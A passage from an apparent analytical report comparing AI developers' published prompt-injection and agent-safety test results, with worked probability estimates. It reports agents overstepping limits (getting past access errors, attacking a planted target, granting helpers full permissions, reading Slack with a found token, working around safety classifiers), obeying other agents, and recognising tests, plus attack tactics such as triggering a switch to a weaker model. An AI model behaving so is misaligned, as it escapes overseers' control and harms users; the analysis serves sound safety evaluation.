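This formula can overestimate an attacker's chance of success, as results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attempt on a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.822¹⁵, or about 95%, after 15 attempts, and nearly 100% long before 200. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

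So the attempts were not independent, and the likeliest reason is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's later tests of screen control use 14 scenarios. Eleven out of 14 is 78.6% and eight out of 14 is 57.1%, so the attacker probably broke eleven scenarios and got nowhere in the other three. Suppose that each attempt had a 22.7% chance in those eleven and no chance in the rest. The average over all 14 would still be 17.8%, but the chance of at least one success would reach 77% by the fifteenth attempt and then level off just below 79%. In general, if scenario *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ, the figure to calculate is the average over all *N* scenarios:

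- *P*(*k*) = (1/*N*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ]

This is never higher than the result of applying the simple formula to the average rate. Using the formula with an average single-attempt rate therefore overstates the danger for many users, since a persistent attacker may never get into some set-ups. It also understates the danger for the others, because at 22.7% per attempt an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within three tries. The bookkeeper cannot tell from the average whether the firm's inbox and bank site resemble one of the eleven scenarios or one of the three.

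The formulas also assume that the attacker doesn't learn. An attacker who studies each failure can make the fifteenth attempt much better than the first, which brings the odds of success back up.

### Anthropic's results for screen control

Anthropic's figures for agents that work through a graphical interface have improved greatly since February. The table gives results with extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it acts. For every model below Opus 4.6, the attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios.

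| Model | Attempts that succeeded, without safeguards | Scenarios broken, without safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% (first attempt) | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

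The attacker may have changed between the first row and the later ones, so the size of the improvement since February is uncertain. Fable 5.1's rate works out to two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts and Opus 5's to five, a difference Anthropic attributes to noise. Both resist prompt injection far better than the models customers were using in the spring.

The safeguards had surprisingly little effect in the computer-use tests. The classifiers that check incoming content made no difference to the results for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. With Opus 4.8, they reduced the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the attacker succeeded in one more scenario than without them. In the programming tests with the stronger attacker, the same kind of classifier cut the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. Perhaps malicious text is harder to detect in a screenshot than in a file. Whatever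 the cause, customers whose agents work through the screen rely mostly on the model's own training for protection.

That training also seems to depend on the model having time to reason. The July card gave Opus 5 a rate of 0.39% without extended reasoning, slightly better than its rate with reasoning. Gray Swan later found that a default setting had left reasoning on in those runs. The corrected figure is 3.57%, about twenty times the rate with reasoning. Anthropic's incorrect figure had stood for several weeks. A business that turns reasoning off to save time or money may lose most of the protection.

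Anthropic has reported results for the stronger version of Shade only in programming. That attacker succeeded in nearly every programming scenario, although programming had looked like the safe setting in February, when Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. An equally well-trained attacker would probably do better in computer-use tests too, so the 0.07% figure is best read as a result against last summer's attacker.

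### The zero in the browser test

Anthropic's best-known result comes from its browser test, in which agents running inside Cowork face attacks written by professional testers. The "full safeguards" setting is auto mode, which combines the incoming classifiers with the automatic reviewer. Anthropic says the reviewer covers actions in the browser.

| Model | Test | Attempts that succeeded, without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with auto mode |
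|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July, 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July, 129 scenarios | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July, 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September, 110 scenarios | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September, 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

For Opus 4.8, 0.08% means one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. Nearly a third of the attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 on its own, and none succeeded with auto mode running, so in the browser, unlike on the desktop, much of the protection comes from safeguards outside the model.

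Testers developed the attacks for the browser test against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against newer models. Nobody in the test studied auto mode and tried to get around it, which is what a serious attacker would do first. The test therefore doesn't support The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser.

The absence of successes could also be due to chance. If *n* independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate the probability of seeing no successes, (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, is roughly 5%. With 129 scenarios, that upper limit is 2.3% of scenarios. Using all 1,290 attempts would lower it to 0.23%, but ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so the higher limit is safer.

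The September results also showed that a different safeguard can make prompt injection more likely to succeed. When a classifier flags a Fable 5.1 request as possibly seeking help with hacking or biological weapons, it can pass the request to an older model. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts without auto mode, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. By that count, roughly 12% of attacks succeeded after a switch and under 1% without one. An attacker might therefore benefit from adding text that looks like hacking to get the task switched to a weaker model. Auto mode stopped all of these attacks, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

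Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, have since come out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test Anthropic reports, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. The card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's review of it, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2's rates may be higher or lower than Fable 5.1's.

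### One benchmark and two scores for Opus 5

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark is the nearest thing to a common measure. In an indirect injection, the attack arrives in content the agent reads rather than in the user's message. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Contestants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept those that worked across many models. The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios that cover programming, other software tools and screen control.

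In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. In between, Gray Swan added a second quarter's worth of attacks, and the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI used almost the same larger set, with 1,810 attacks.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, smaller set | Success within 15 attempts, larger set |
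|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not listed | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not listed | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Every model with two scores did worse on the larger set, which suggests that the new attacks are harder and that Opus 5 did not get weaker. The test conditions changed too. In September, Anthropic required outside testers to keep its misuse classifiers on, so an older model answered some requests. That probably explains little of the rise in successful attacks, because the share that succeeded on this benchmark was about the same whether or not the older model was used. The right figure for comparisons with Astra is 4.8%.

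On that basis, Anthropic's models are clearly better at resisting prompt injection. An attacker with 15 tries was more than eight times as likely to succeed against Astra as against Fable 5.1. Differences in the safeguards used during testing don't explain the gap, since OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their prompt injection classifiers.

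Fable 5.1's 1.0% is uncertain, however, because it rests on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs. With so few, chance could have halved or doubled it. It is also an average over very different kinds of work. The rate within 15 attempts was 0.0% for software tools, 0.3% for programming and 4.1% for screen control. The screen-control rate is the relevant one for a bookkeeper whose agent clicks through a bank's website.

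New models have an advantage on this benchmark too. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, and those models tend to score worse, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparisons. This makes the comparison fairer for older models, but the newest models still face attacks designed for other models. Fable 5.1 and Astra will probably score worse once contestants have had time to tailor attacks to them.

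Gray Swan is a separate company, so its benchmark is better evidence than a test that a developer designs and scores alone. But the benchmark is not wholly independent, because staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the competition paper with staff of the British and American government institutes, and each developer decides which results go into its own system card.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in its internal test, up from 96.23%. The earlier figure matches the one that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules.

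OpenAI's internal test shows an eighteenfold improvement from Sol to Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Measuring success over 15 attempts narrows the ratio between models, which explains some of this gap. But at Astra's 0.21% success rate per attempt in OpenAI's test, 15 independent attempts would succeed only 3.1% of the time, well below 8.5%. Gray Swan's contestants evidently found attacks that work better on Astra than those in OpenAI's test.

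The likely reason is that GPT-Red supplies the attacks both for training the model and for the internal test, and a model tends to do best against attacks from the source it trained on. For its separate tests of attempts to elicit harmful answers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. OpenAI mentions no such precaution in its account of the prompt injection test.

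The two tests also disagree about OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna.

| Model | Attack success, OpenAI's internal test | Success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the safest of the three models in the internal test, though the differences were small. It was the weakest on the benchmark by a clear margin, so a customer who chose by the internal results would have picked the model that Gray Swan's attackers compromised most often.

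OpenAI tested Dots, its persistent agents, in a form closer to the finished product. None of the 16,600 attack emails was scored as a success, nor were any of 2,638 further attempts in which the attacker refined its approach. If the attempts were independent, these results would put the true success rates below about 0.02% and 0.11%, respectively. The results are encouraging for a product whose main job includes reading its user's email, and OpenAI deserves credit for testing that route.

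The zeros don't capture the full risk, because OpenAI was still addressing known vulnerabilities at launch. Attacks typically needed preparation, which is more likely to deter casual fraudsters than a gang that expects to make money. Many people will want a persistent agent to handle their bills without asking, and a user who gives that instruction comes close to the "very permissive" user in OpenAI's caveat.

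OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, where the company posts its system cards, listed no card for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra among its updates on 24 November, so the September figures for the original Astra are the most recent available.

### What a low rate means across millions of users

If a million people's agents each read one attack, about 700 attacks would succeed at Fable 5.1's screen-control rate of 0.07%, and about 2,100 would succeed at Astra's internal rate of 0.21%. Because email is almost free to send, an attacker may find either number worthwhile.

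These estimates could easily be too high. Testers choose strong attacks, whereas many of the attacks that reach a real inbox will be crude. Anthropic also argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Both points are reasonable, but they apply better to a company's custom-built agent than to a consumer product. An attacker can subscribe to the same agent that the bookkeeper uses, connect it to a spare inbox and practise there, then send the victim only the attack that worked.

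Losses are also likely to come in bursts rather than at the steady rate these sums suggest. All customers of a product run the same model with much the same safeguards, so an attack that works on one customer will often work on others with similar set-ups. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. Almost nothing may get through for long periods, and then a single attack may work on thousands of people within hours. In that case the average rate matters less than how quickly the developer notices and blocks the attack, which none of these tests measures.

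The longer an agent runs, the more chances an attacker has. If an attacker sends the bookkeeper's agent one email a week for a year, and each email independently has a 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. The true figure would be lower if the firm's set-up is hard to attack, and higher if the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

### Which developers publish rates

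According to VentureBeat, prompt injection was for years a known risk that nobody quantified. Anthropic's February card broke down its prompt injection rates by type of work, number of attempts and safeguards, and OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 in August.

| Developer | Rates in its own documents | What the rates cover | Rates for its models in Anthropic's cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Claude models on screens, in browsers and in programming, mostly with and without safeguards. The browser test uses Cowork | |
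| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in an internal test, Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Dots against attack emails | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Google | Not established | | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% |
| Meta | Not established | | Muse Spark, 16.5% |
| xAI | Not established | | Not established |

"Not established" means that a company may or may not have published its own rates. The figures for Google and Meta come from a competitor's documents and describe models, not finished agents. Muse Spark's 16.5% does not measure the Muse agent, because Meta's Sentinel also checks what the agent proposes to do. If Sentinel works well, the product could be much safer than the model, so a customer would need a rate for Muse as Meta ships it.

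Anthropic's figures are the most useful of the five because they separate screen control from programming and show what each layer adds. OpenAI describes its Gray Swan result as a single rate covering programming, software tools and screen control. A combined rate can hide large differences, since Fable 5.1's rate for screen control was four times its average.

### What the developers' tests leave out

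The clearest gap is the lack of a recent attempt by outsiders to break the newest models as customers get them. Anthropic described one in an earlier card, a live bug bounty in which participants directly attacked what was then its latest model. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic said that model's bounty was still being set up, and it reported none in the September card for Fable 5.1. The public therefore stopped getting results from Anthropic's most realistic test at about the time its other results became so good. This may just be a matter of scheduling, but the low attack success rates would be more convincing if bounty results supported them.

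The tests also measure how well an agent resists prompt injection without measuring how useful it remains. An agent that ignored every request in every email would score perfectly but fail at legitimate tasks such as paying an emailed bill. OpenAI says its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but neither company's prompt injection results include the share of such tasks that the agent completed under the same settings. Customers therefore can't tell how much the extra protection reduces the agent's usefulness.

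Neither company names an acceptable rate of successful attacks in these results. Anthropic says it checked the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, which is helpful, but it doesn't give a rate at which it would have held the model back. Without one, the 4.1% rate on screens can't be judged a pass or a fail. Customers have to decide whether it is low enough for their use. It may well be for drafting replies, but it probably isn't for making payments.

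Anthropic's attack success rate measures how often an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction. It also leaves out one of the bookkeeper's main worries, since an agent could pay every forged invoice that contained no injected instruction without raising the rate.

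## Developers' own tests of harmful requests and unauthorised actions

Prompt injection tests don't cover misuse or unauthorised actions, so developers test for those separately. OpenAI has tested unauthorised actions in some detail and found them much rarer with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases in a deliberately difficult office test. The evidence on misuse is more limited, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that newer models aren't always safer.

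### Requests to do harm

To test for misuse, developers give a model a request that breaks their rules and the tools to carry it out. They have to grade what the agent does as well as what it writes, because an agent could email fake invoices and then write a refusal. OpenAI grades both, using conversations that represent difficult examples from real use, including some in which the model can act through outside services connected to ChatGPT. Astra was better than Sol at recognising harm in these requests and at avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives planning a violent attack and committing fraud as examples of requests that Astra handles more safely.

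The results for hacking are more mixed. In one set of simulated agent environments, OpenAI gave Astra a safety score of 99.2%, below Sol's 99.8%. In a second set, Astra scored 99.7% and Sol 98.5%. These scores are for the models alone. OpenAI also tested whether the monitor that blocks dangerous hacking works as well in Dots as in Codex, its programming agent. The monitor blocked 87.5% of high-risk hacking activity in Dots and 85% in the comparison set-up, so about one case in eight got past it in Dots.

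OpenAI tests for harmful intent spread over several messages using conversations about violence and self-harm, in which typically no single message reveals the intent. It reports significant gains for Astra. It is unclear how far those gains carry over to fraud, because the steps of an invoice scheme can look like ordinary office work even when read together.

Anthropic tests separately for malicious use of its programming agent, malicious computer use and influence campaigns run by agents. It found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, cooperates with misuse "somewhat more readily" than Opus 5 and is also readier to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, so the upgrade seems to have improved protection against attacks by third parties while weakening protection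 against misuse by the user.

That may partly be a deliberate trade-off. An agent can rarely check whether the person typing is the finance director, and one that demanded proof every time would be useless to the real one. But an invoice fraudster would make the same claim, and an agent with access to a mailbox can act on it four hundred times.

### A simulated office with traps in it

OpenAI's most relevant test for unauthorised actions has the agent work in realistic office software, including email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales applications. OpenAI made the tasks difficult by including ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, and nobody attacks the agent during the test. An invoice task of this kind might involve two suppliers with nearly identical names, and a bookkeeper who asked the agent to prepare a payment but not to submit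 it.

Every task includes a way for the agent to finish it without causing harm. OpenAI ran each model with and without the confirmation policy, which is on by default for users.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, without policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
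| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disrupted services | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy, which gives the model written rules about when to ask, cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra without the policy did slightly better than Sol with it, probably because OpenAI had trained more of the caution into the model. Customers get the policy by default, so for them upgrading from Sol to Astra cut unauthorised transactions from 7.4% to 4.3%. This reduction of about two-fifths is worthwhile but much smaller than the fall from 38.0% to 6.8% between the two models without the policy.

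The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, possibly because an agent can follow a rule about when to ask only if it notices that the rule applies. A purchase is easy to notice, but a leak may look like part of the job, as when an agent shares a whole folder with a client who needed one file. If this is the reason, more rules about when to ask won't help much, and limits on what the agent can share would probably work better.

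OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks alongside the rates, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The rise in leaks from 4.3% to 4.5% is best read as no change. The categories also seem to use different sets of tasks, because the overall rate is lower than the rate for transactions alone, which would be impossible if every rate covered the same tasks.

Ordinary work contains fewer traps than these tests, so the 4.3% rate does not predict the risk for an average payment. But some of a firm's payments do contain such traps. If the bookkeeper's agent handled 20 of them in a year, each with an independent 4.3% risk, the chance of at least one unauthorised transaction would be 1 − 0.957²⁰, or about 58%. The rate also ignores the amount involved, so a duplicate order for printer paper may count the same as a month's payroll.

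### Why the launch figures were different

When OpenAI launched Astra, it published rates of 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. The system card shows a smaller improvement on what appears to be the same test, from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra.

A footnote to the launch post offers the likeliest explanation. To compare models from different developers, OpenAI used a simple set-up without the confirmation policy or the automatic reviewer, and it says that Codex's more complex configuration can produce different error rates. Both pairs of figures can therefore be correct. They give quite different impressions of the improvement:

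| Set-up | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, simple set-up | 22.0% | 2.4% | 89% |
| System card, without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |
| Launch post, with automatic reviewer | 4.3% | 1.8% | 58% |

The improvement looks smaller when the set-up is closer to what customers use, because the safeguards were already catching many of Sol's mistakes. A week after launch, OpenAI told business customers that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol. In the same launch post, OpenAI notes that Codex users never experience the version without confirmation. The 58% or 63% figure is therefore more relevant to a business deciding whether to upgrade.

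OpenAI also says it ran this benchmark "during training". If staff could see the scores while they were still adjusting the model, they may have favoured versions that did well on this test, and the model might then fail more often on new tasks. OpenAI doesn't say that the model was trained on the benchmark's tasks.

In the launch post, three Claude models had rates of 18.3% (Fable 5), 11.5% (Opus 5) and 9.5% (Fable 5.1). On this evidence Astra takes unauthorised actions about a quarter as often as Fable 5.1, but attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded far more often against Astra than against Fable 5.1. A customer worried about both risks therefore has no clearly safer choice. The comparison of rates deserves some caution because OpenAI wrote the tasks and decided what counted as a failure, and because the Claude models ran without the automatic reviewer that Anthropic now supplies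 in most of its apps. Even so, the set-up alone probably can't explain a fourfold gap.

### Warnings, rejections and a planted target

OpenAI tested whether an agent that hits a barrier stops and tells the user or looks for a way around it. Each run started in the middle of an office task, just after the agent had hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error or a content rule. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get past the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's rate was 17.4% in a slightly updated version of the test later in September.

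These are high rates, though OpenAI says the situations were mostly low-stakes and that its production safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. The right behaviour can also be hard to define, because error messages are often glitches and people expect a capable assistant to try another way. An agent that gave up at every error would finish very little. Still, the bookkeeper would want to hear about the spending limit before the agent found its own solution, and Astra kept going in roughly one run in five or six.

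Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer's rejection, a much better result than it had with "access denied" errors. Sol tried in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps that OpenAI had left in the reviewer's configuration. The wording may explain the difference between Astra's two results, because a rejection includes an instruction not to attempt anything similar, while an "access denied" error only reports that something failed. Software makers could easily test this by writing clearer error messages for agents.

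OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on the same tasks. The results are therefore better evidence on this point than those from the office benchmark.

For the third test, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark in which a model has to break into a system it is authorised to attack and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI then hid a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. Reaching the second flag took enough effort that a model could not do it by accident. Sol mounted a substantial attack on this flag in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs and failed honestly in the rest.

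OpenAI designed the test after similar problems led to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the card to add caveats about the zero result. The test covers two planted services during unusually difficult hacking problems, and OpenAI says the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority elsewhere. OpenAI did not train Astra on imitations of this test, but its training does generally penalise cheating and unauthorised actions, so the zero is some evidence that the training carried over to an unfamiliar case. The 19% is more informative for a bookkeeper, because a spending limit is much more like an error message than a hacking contest.

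A fourth test measured whether agents follow instructions from other agents. The model was given a browsing task but no internet connection. It could only access a stored message board full of posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol posted or otherwise engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and followed the instructions in none.

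Astra improved most over Sol in the tests closest to the Hugging Face incident, where rates of 55.4% and 52% fell to zero. In the office test with default settings, unwanted outcomes fell by a little under two-thirds. Serious and unmistakable violations may be easier to train away than misjudgements about who may see a file. The baseline also makes Astra's progress look larger. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intent more often than GPT-5.5 did in programming tasks, so some of the improvement since then reverses that decline.

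### What happens in everyday work

Tests designed to provoke failures show which failures are possible. Developers can estimate how often such failures occur by using tasks from their own staff's work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had given its programming agents, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending. A language model simulated the replies from files and other software. A monitor graded each ending from 0 to 4, where 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

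The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135%). Neither received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader harmful plan. The monitor gave milder flags, for faults such as overstating confidence, on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials.

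One user asked Astra only to debug a system that was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the secret token of a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. Another user wanted a helper that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions, leaving it with almost no restraints.

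A rate of 0.063% is about one task in 1,600. OpenAI regrades only the last turn of each conversation, so the rate for whole tasks could be higher. The tasks come from engineers at an AI company, who probably give their agents wider access than an accounts department would. OpenAI treats the results more as a guide to internal risk than to its customers' risk.

While monitoring real internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off, much as Astra did. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. In them, the model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of a separate goal. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions.

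The two companies' rates can't be compared directly, because Anthropic counts completions and OpenAI counts tasks. A completion is usually a single model response, and a long computer task may need hundreds of them. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 commands per task in XLANG Lab's office workflows. If each command took one completion, and the cases were spread out evenly, 0.01% of completions would correspond to about 3% of tasks of that length. The true share is probably much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and most tasks are shorter. A figure per task would be easier to interpret.

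Anthropic's earlier cards describe similar results qualitatively. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions", and rated its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5's scores on computer-use safety tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

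| Developer | Requests to do harm | Unauthorised actions in tests | Unauthorised actions in staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Astra safer than Sol | Astra 3.0% in the office test, with the confirmation policy | Astra 0.063% of simulated tasks, serious cases only |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 somewhat more cooperative with misuse than Opus 5. Refusal rates for computer use not established | Fable 5.1 9.5%, in OpenAI's simple set-up | Mythos 5.1 under 0.01% of completions, workarounds of safeguards |
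| Google | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established |

OpenAI's comparison of developers includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but gives it no score for computer-use safety, and it has no column for Meta or xAI, so it doesn't fill the gaps marked "not established".

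### Agents that keep working

A persistent agent faces two difficulties that don't arise in a single task. Its permissions can change while it is working, and it has to keep the limits of many jobs separate. Suppose the bookkeeper lets a dot spend up to £5,000 on an office move. The move finishes on Thursday, and an invoice for six more chairs arrives on Friday. Nobody has told the dot that its authority has lapsed, but a sensible human assistant would ask whether it had.

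OpenAI first tested whether Astra pushes harder when it has more time. It repeated several of the earlier tests with a simulated clock and time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year. Astra persisted past warnings in 17.2% of runs with four minutes and 15.0% of runs with a year. More time alone does not seem to make the problem worse. However, Astra used less simulated time in the one-year runs, and OpenAI suggests that the lower rate there may reflect less effort rather than more restraint.

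In the next test, OpenAI changed the situation partway through a task, for instance by withdrawing a permission. Dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%). They passed all 17 in which the change of permission was explicit, and the four failures involved some ambiguity about the limits. With only 49 episodes, the true pass rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. The 17 passes are also consistent with a true failure rate of 10% for explicit changes.

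The most worrying result comes from OpenAI's tests on chains of tasks. Each episode had an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, all in the same working environment. The limits of the agent's authority often changed from one task to the next without the user saying so, and the agent had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five intermediate tasks and in 19.7% with ten.

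OpenAI's examples of moderate violations are carrying information from one job into an unrelated one and editing a shared document without being asked. It found no severe breaches or leaks. Whether a moderate violation is acceptable depends on the information involved. For example, mentioning one client's prices in a message to another might not count as severe but could still lose the firm a customer.

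The rise has two possible causes. More tasks mean more chances to go wrong, even if the risk per task stays the same. Alternatively, a longer history may make the limits harder to keep apart, in which case each further task is riskier than the last. If the risk per intervening task were constant, a rate of 8.6% after five would imply

- risk per task = 1 − (1 − 0.086)^(1/5) ≈ 1.8%
- expected rate after ten tasks = 1 − (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 16.5%

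The measured 19.7% is somewhat higher than 16.5%, which is weak evidence for the second cause, but OpenAI doesn't give the sample sizes needed to rule out chance. Even if the rate stayed at 1.8%, about 59% of chains would contain a violation after 50 intervening tasks. OpenAI didn't test chains that long, and its tests changed authority unusually often. But OpenAI sells Dots for recurring work, and an agent that handles a firm's bills might do 50 tasks in a few weeks.

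Some of these problems can be fixed. Astra's results in the longer chains improved when OpenAI set an explicit reasoning budget rather than only a time budget. The perfect score on explicit changes suggests that users should state when a permission ends and developers should make permissions expire by default, as Meta's option to limit access to a set period allows. Both measures would reduce reliance on the agent's ability to infer its limits.

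Two other results were good. OpenAI sent dots misleading notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, and found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, which puts the true rate below about 2%. In a harder version of the office test, limited to the cases most likely to go wrong, dots' overall rate of severe misalignment was 0.84%. This isn't comparable with the 3.0% in the main test because it counts only severe outcomes.

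### When a model suspects a test

All these results rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than usual, or less careful if it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

OpenAI checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. In the simulation of staff tasks, Astra showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. The simulation was fairly realistic by another measure. When OpenAI gave a judge model the real and simulated versions of a task, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

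Voiced suspicion can't explain Astra's improvement in that simulation. Suppose Astra behaved well in all of the 9.6% of cases where it voiced suspicion, and only because it suspected a test. Its rate of serious flags in the remaining cases would be 0.063% ÷ 0.904, or about 0.07%, still roughly half of Sol's. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

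Unexpressed suspicion is harder to rule out, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is generally less informative to monitors than Sol's. A count based on written reasoning may therefore miss more suspicions in Astra than in Sol, which would make the comparison between the two models less reliable.

The problem is probably worse in tests that look artificial. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results OpenAI includes in the card, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Given that rate and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In the planted-target test, Astra's reasoning about how OpenAI would grade it was mostly about whether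 the problem was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about the planted target. This difference makes Astra's zero result mildly reassuring, since a model that had spotted the trap would have had an obvious reason to avoid it.

The office test could overstate or understate how often Astra makes unauthorised transactions. Its traps make failures more common than in normal work, but a pair of near-identical suppliers and an oddly vague instruction might also lead a model to recognise the test and act more carefully. Astra's rate could therefore be higher than 4.3% on a real task of the same difficulty.

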